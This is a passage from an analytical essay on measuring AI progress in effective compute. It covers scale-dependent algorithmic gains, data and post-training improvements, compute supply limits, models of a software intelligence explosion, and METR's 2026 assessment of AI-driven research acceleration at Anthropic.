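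A growth rate for algorithmic efficiency also needs a reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. As compute grows 4.2-fold a year, their efficiency gain over LSTMs rises by 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at about 2x. The 2x figure is probably too low. Forethought cites one study that puts the gain from mixtures of experts at 7x at 10²² FLOP and another that puts it at 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP, and both found that the gain increases with scale.

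This is a problem for forecasts because the growth rate of effective compute depends on the reference year when gains vary with scale. Cotra and Davidson stated their requirements in terms of 2020 methods, which already included the Transformer. A forecaster who combined such a requirement with growth measured against LSTMs could credit developers with 63% a year of progress they had already made, an error of about 130-fold over ten years.

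### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The Transformer runs stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM runs below 10¹⁷, so reaching 10²³ means extending the curves by five or six orders of magnitude. Small errors grow quickly over that distance. The 63% annual rise implies that the gain grows roughly as C^0.34. If the true exponent were 0.44, the gain would be three times as large after five orders of magnitude. In the revision, the extrapolated gain fell by half even though the measured gains rose slightly. Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity analysis produced totals from 485x to 35,860x.

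The LSTM curve is the less reliable of the two. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might have narrowed the gap. Earlier estimates provide one partial check at an intermediate scale. For 2017, the original extrapolation gives a 91x gain from replacing LSTMs, while Ho and colleagues had estimated 60x and another study had found 20x to 50x at about 10¹⁹ FLOP. The extrapolated figure looks somewhat high, but not absurd.

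The experiments are good evidence that replacing the LSTM helped larger runs more, but they can't establish whether that gain is 500x or 30,000x at the frontier. They also provide little evidence about progress since 2023.

Architecture is also not the whole explanation. A LessWrong comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, notes that DeepMind's Gopher matches the open model families Cerebras-GPT and Pythia on a common-sense benchmark with roughly a tenth of the compute. Better training data might account for the difference, since Gopher's developers followed the older advice on parameters and data, and their paper describes no new algorithm that obviously would.

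### Better data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested data and model design together. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public dataset, from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. A recipe covers the architecture, the optimiser and the training settings. They then trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

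At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data increased compute efficiency 12.0x and the newer recipes increased it 3.7x. The two hardly interacted, since adding a data effect to a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, they come to 44x over six years, or about 1.9x a year. That is well below most estimates from released models, though it leaves out post-training and anything that companies kept secret.

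Patel and Han give several reasons why the split may not hold for large models. Much research on model design aims to make large runs possible by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit that can't be measured in a small run. Small models also have little capacity to waste on poor text, but a frontier developer that filtered its data aggressively would have to repeat what was left dozens of times, which works worse than a larger, messier dataset.

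Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found direct evidence for the last point. Filtering helped at low compute, but large models that trained for long enough did best with no filter. They also benefited from documents whose words Mohri had shuffled. At least some of the gain from data therefore shrinks with scale, while the gain from the Transformer grows. Multiplying the 12.0x by an architectural gain measured at 10²³ FLOP would combine two gains that may never apply to the same model.

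### Converting post-training gains into compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) extended the compute-equivalent gain to techniques that developers apply after pretraining. Here C is the training compute, in FLOP, of a model that uses the technique, and C′ is the training compute that a model without it would need to reach the same score.

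Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than running experiments, and those results often give only a lower bound on how much compute a technique is worth. For instance, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM using step-by-step reasoning beat the 540-billion-parameter version not using it on some mathematics problems. Both had trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger one had used about nine times the compute. Most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a 5x increase in training compute, and some more than 20x.

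| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as share of training compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20x on mathematics and facts; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9x on many benchmarks | None | 10x |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26x on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200x |
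| Training on human instructions and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900x at following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

The largest figures are the least informative, because the calculated gain is larger when extra pretraining helps less with the task. In one case, a better way of training the model that checks solutions raised a mathematics score by 8 percentage points. About 200 times more pretraining compute had raised it by 20 points, so Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of 200^(8/20), or about 8x. If the extra pretraining had added only 4 points, the same 8-point improvement would have counted as 200^(8/4), or 40,000x, even though the technique was no better.

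If no amount of extra pretraining would produce the ability, C′ doesn't exist and the gain is undefined. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many agent systems. For example, a language model connected to laboratory equipment can run a chemistry experiment, which no text-only model can do, however large it is. They suggest comparing agent systems with each other instead, which gives a usable ranking but doesn't convert the gains into pretraining compute.

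### Adding unhobbling to the total

Efficiency estimates based on benchmark scores already include some of the gains from post-training, so adding a separate allowance for unhobbling would count those gains twice. A forecaster can avoid this by measuring pretraining efficiency from loss, then multiplying by the gain from the whole post-training package, tested on the same base model. Multiplying the separate gains from each technique would probably overstate the total. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish when several techniques target the same task, but they had too little data to measure the effect.

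Recent evidence suggests that the post-training term is large. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* examined 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal base-model loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year. The frontier for open-weight reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The 6.9 points can't all count as efficiency, since developers also used more compute for post-training and let models reason for longer.

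Reinforcement learning is also hard to convert into effective compute because its benefit probably depends on the size of the base model. A model has to succeed sometimes before a developer can reward its successes, and Forethought notes that small models plateau far below larger ones. Nobody has published a clean function from training compute to the gain from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* describes its estimates as highly uncertain, partly because it isn't always clear whether a reasoning model and its supposed predecessor share the same base model.

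Training FLOP leaves out the compute a model uses to answer. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models by what happens when they get more compute for a task than they used in training. Early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 seem to have stopped improving at about that point. Some newer models keep improving well beyond it, at least in some domains, and Tillman thinks labs began to master this only within the past year. Such a model has no single level of capability to convert into effective compute, so its compute-equivalent gain depends on how much the user is willing to spend.

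### Whether effective compute is one quantity

A single measure of effective compute treats any tenfold gain in efficiency as equivalent to ten times the compute. The experiments contradict this for large changes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the simple product of algorithms and compute misspecified, and gives an extreme case where better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. In that case, capability would eventually stop growing if compute did, whereas under the simple product, better algorithms could substitute for compute indefinitely.

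Different sources of progress also improve different abilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models. More pretraining tends to bring broader gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that reinforcement learning and the ability to handle images aren't efficiency improvements. That seems too strong for reinforcement learning, since a smaller model with it can match a larger one without it on many benchmarks, although the size difference it makes up for varies by benchmark.

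Scale dependence matters less if compute grows at a steady rate, because a gain proportional to C^0.34 then also grows steadily and one annual figure can cover both. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a study of whether cheaper models will catch up with the frontier, uses a single rate for algorithms and data on the grounds that scale-dependent gains of this kind would not change its results. A single rate fails when compute growth changes. At 4.5-fold annual compute growth, the scale-dependent part of the gain over LSTMs rises 1.7-fold a year. If compute growth fell to twofold, that part would rise only 1.3-fold, so a forecaster who lowered the compute term but not the efficiency term would predict too much progress.

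Even then, progress at fixed compute need not be as slow as the past suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation for the experimental results. Researchers may have developed methods that favour large runs because they expected compute to grow. If the supply were fixed, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs. This possibility also matters for whether automated research could speed up progress without more hardware.

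The single number works reasonably well over small increases in compute. Across a fourfold increase, the interval in Anthropic's former testing rule, even the gain from replacing LSTMs changes by a factor of only about 1.6, and most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested appear to vary much less. A company can therefore use effective compute without much error to compare this year's methods with last year's, at the scale of its next model and on the same mix of tasks. The long-range forecasts cover increases of about five orders of magnitude, over which the gain from replacing LSTMs changes about 50-fold.

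## Projections of slowdown and of acceleration by automated research

### Limits on physical compute

Compute for the largest training runs has grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, and this cannot continue indefinitely. Training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year, while Epoch AI finds that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At those rates, the largest run's share of world capacity rises by about half each year. If the largest run used 5% of capacity, the largest run about seven years later would need all of it. Developers can also increase compute by training for longer, but a rival who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake a run that lasts too long.

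Growth in the chip supply has slowed. The computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If additions keep growing at that rate, total capacity will eventually grow about 2.5-fold a year too. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

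Leading companies have outpaced the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the global stock tripled. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI notes could power 1.5 million average American homes. Four more years of tripling would bring OpenAI to about 154 gigawatts, enough for some 120 million homes, or nearly every household in the United States. Money would also run short. The largest known AI data centre has a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. At that price, OpenAI's expansion in 2028 alone would cost over $1 trillion.

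In May 2025, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated growth rates under these constraints. He projected that the compute used in frontier training would grow 4.5-fold a year until 2027, then 1.55-fold a year between 2028 and 2031. He also expected growth in the number of frontier researchers, adjusted for quality, to fall from 50% a year to 10% as investment reached its limits. These were rough personal estimates, and the researcher estimate covered only humans.

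If algorithms still became three times as efficient each year, Lifland's slowdown would cut the growth of effective compute from 13.5-fold to about 4.7-fold a year. An increase of five orders of magnitude would then take 7.5 years instead of 4.5.

Algorithmic progress would probably slow too. Researchers test ideas by training models, so if computing power grows more slowly, so will the number and size of their experiments. Gains that depend on scale would also grow more slowly. If compute grew 1.55-fold a year, the gain from replacing LSTMs would rise 1.16-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, and that power, capital or the wider economy may come to limit that growth.

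Reinforcement learning could cause a different slowdown. METR tracks a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from 2026, calculates that this horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow faster than total compute only while it is a small part of the total.

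### A decade of progress in a year

Aschenbrenner expected automated research to outweigh any such slowdown. At his baseline of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, ten years of algorithmic progress come to five orders of magnitude, or a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. Achieving that in one year would mean doubling efficiency about every 22 days instead of every seven months. But if algorithmic efficiency already grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the same gain represents only five years of progress.

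Aschenbrenner expected leading developers to have tens of millions of AI chips by 2027, enough to run automated researchers equivalent to 100 million human researchers working day and night. A developer could also run fewer copies at higher speed. He suggested a million copies at 100 times human speed, each doing a year's work in less than four days.

Aschenbrenner accepted that sharing a limited supply of computing power for experiments would hold these AI researchers back, but his projection required only a tenfold speed-up from perhaps a millionfold increase in research effort. He thought they could test many ideas in small runs and extrapolate the results, and that much unhobbling requires little pretraining. They could also spend the equivalent of months thinking about each experiment, write code with fewer bugs, and develop better intuitions by learning from every published paper and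 every past experiment at their company.

Better planning and fewer bugs would save compute, but a developer that now wastes 90% of its experiments can gain at most a factor of ten by eliminating the waste, and only once. Relying on small runs could also miss some of the largest gains, which evidence suggests appear only at scale. The unhobbling argument is stronger, because several post-training techniques have brought large gains with little compute.

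### When progress feeds on itself

A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress that comes from AI systems improving AI software while computing hardware stays about fixed. Whether one occurs depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Davidson describes the usual way to estimate this with a parameter called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs.

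If r is 2, for example, efficiency doubles twice each time research inputs double. The threshold for an explosion is 1, and a simple model shows why. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R research input, and suppose that the growth rate of A is

g = c × R^λ × A^(−β).

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra research helps, and β measures how much harder improvements become as methods advance. If R grows at a steady rate, g settles at λ/β times that rate, so r = λ/β.

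If AI does all the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A and the equation becomes g = c × A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ exceeds β, that is, if r exceeds 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 7%. With λ = 0.4 and the same β, r is 0.8 and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7%.

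*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* generalises this condition. Better algorithms raise AI capability, which raises research output, which improves algorithms again. Progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs if a 1% rise in efficiency increases the flow of new improvements by more than 1%, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. A rough calibration puts the threshold at 15% more research productivity for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimated figure since coding agents arrived is about 9%. That estimate comes from reported gains among engineers and has been rising, so it doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

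In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that fully automated AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means all AI progress at recent rates, including growth in compute, and is worth roughly one order of magnitude of effective compute. Aschenbrenner's five orders of magnitude therefore correspond to about five such years, so their estimates imply a probability between 20% and 60% for a jump of that size.

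Effective compute would be a poor measure of an explosion that changed how AI works. If each doubling of compute under a new approach brought as much capability as a thousandfold increase does under the current one, a 100-fold efficiency gain within the new approach would equal a gain of about 20 orders of magnitude under the current one. Both figures would be correct, but they would imply very different growth rates.

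### Whether growing compute has inflated r

Past measurements of r come from a period when training runs were growing quickly. An improvement that is worth 1.1x when discovered might be worth 4x once training runs are a thousand times larger. Counting it as a 4x gain would exaggerate how much research alone can achieve, because compute would hardly grow during a software intelligence explosion. The dependence on scale that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* emphasises is therefore a reason to lower estimates of r.

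Davidson accepts the objection but argues that the correction is small if companies compare each year's methods with the previous year's. In his hypothetical example, a company measures a gain of about 3.3x in a year when its largest run grows threefold, from 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To remove the effect of scale, the company trains a model with the new methods on only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5x.

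Even this modest correction could matter if r is near the threshold. Since r is a ratio of growth rates, the comparison should use logarithms, and the logarithm of 2.5 is 24% smaller than that of 3.3. An r of 1.2 would fall to 0.91, which changes the prediction from an explosion to a slowdown. These numbers are invented, so we can't tell from them which side of the threshold the real value is on. Davidson asks companies to publish data that would settle this, which they could produce by training one smaller model with each year's methods.

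### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best direct evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from August to October 2026. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

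The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic understated its earlier results or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The estimate was about 1.7 before METR added recent unreleased internal models, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

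METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that researchers also found no bottlenecks in computing power or data holding Anthropic back. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

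Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which would allow a direct comparison with Aschenbrenner's forecast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

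The assessment matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, while the company said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

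The main rival explanation is that Anthropic was late in scaling up reinforcement learning. After METR's assessment appeared, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's reasoning models had already made the frontier on the ordinary Epoch Capabilities Index about twice as steep in 2024. Anthropic's own trend steepened by a similar factor, but only in late 2025. Each company had therefore sped up about twofold once, and the frontier as a whole had not sped up fourfold. Few people credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, since the agents of 2024 were much weaker.

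This explanation fits the lower estimate for all developers and METR's view that other factors helped start the acceleration. However, Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation holds only if large-scale reinforcement learning arrived some months later. It also doesn't address the redacted evidence on why progress was still fast a year after the bend. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 is inconclusive, because delayed work may explain it.

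If reinforcement learning caused the change, Anthropic's pace should level off or fall back as that kind of training takes up a larger share of compute, whereas if automation caused it, the pace should keep rising as models improve.

### How far twofold is from tenfold

Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up covers algorithmic progress alone, whereas METR's twofold speed-up is in measured capability, which also depends on training compute. If algorithms account for a share s of normal capability progress and the contribution of compute doesn't change, algorithmic progress must become (1 + s)/s times as fast to double the overall rate. *My picture of the present in AI* puts s at perhaps 60% or 80%, which gives a factor of 2.7 or 2.25. Cotra arrives at a similar 2.5 to 3.

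Starting from Aschenbrenner's baseline, algorithmic progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast would improve efficiency 18- to 32-fold in a year. It would have to be three or four times as fast as that to reach his rate of 100,000-fold a year. The gap is wider if only the speed-up due to AI counts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress from AI, which implies that algorithmic progress is only about twice as fast.

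| Quantity | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's overall progress | About 2x | METR's judgement |
| Part of that due to AI | About 1.7x | Lifland and colleagues' conversion |
| Algorithmic progress | About 2.5–3x | Cotra's calculation from 2x overall |
| Research labour | About 10x | Cotra's calculation, highly uncertain |
| Algorithmic progress in Aschenbrenner's forecast | 10x | A decade in a year |

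The estimate for labour is so much higher because researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that research output is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute. With compute unchanged, making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises the labour estimate to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12x, which is consistent with her figure. Kwa (2026) estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, based on the eightfold increase in code that Anthropic's staff merge each day. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

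Under Cotra's assumption, tenfold algorithmic progress would take 100 times as much labour, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. A million AI researchers working at 100 times human speed would supply far more than that. But extra labour would help much less if it is a poor substitute for experiments. For example, if research output were the harmonic mean of labour and experimental compute, even unlimited labour could only double output.

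Anthropic may already be close to that ceiling or past it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore treats the assessment as evidence against the strongest versions of the compute bottleneck, but thinks a bottleneck could still appear later. He now finds an intelligence explosion moderately more likely, but says it "could go either way". Even without one, he expects fully automated research to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

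Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts more. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. One of their simpler methods puts the first milestone at the end of 2027 by extending the recent pace, with no further acceleration. That date could therefore be right even if progress never becomes ten times faster, as long as the recent pace continues.
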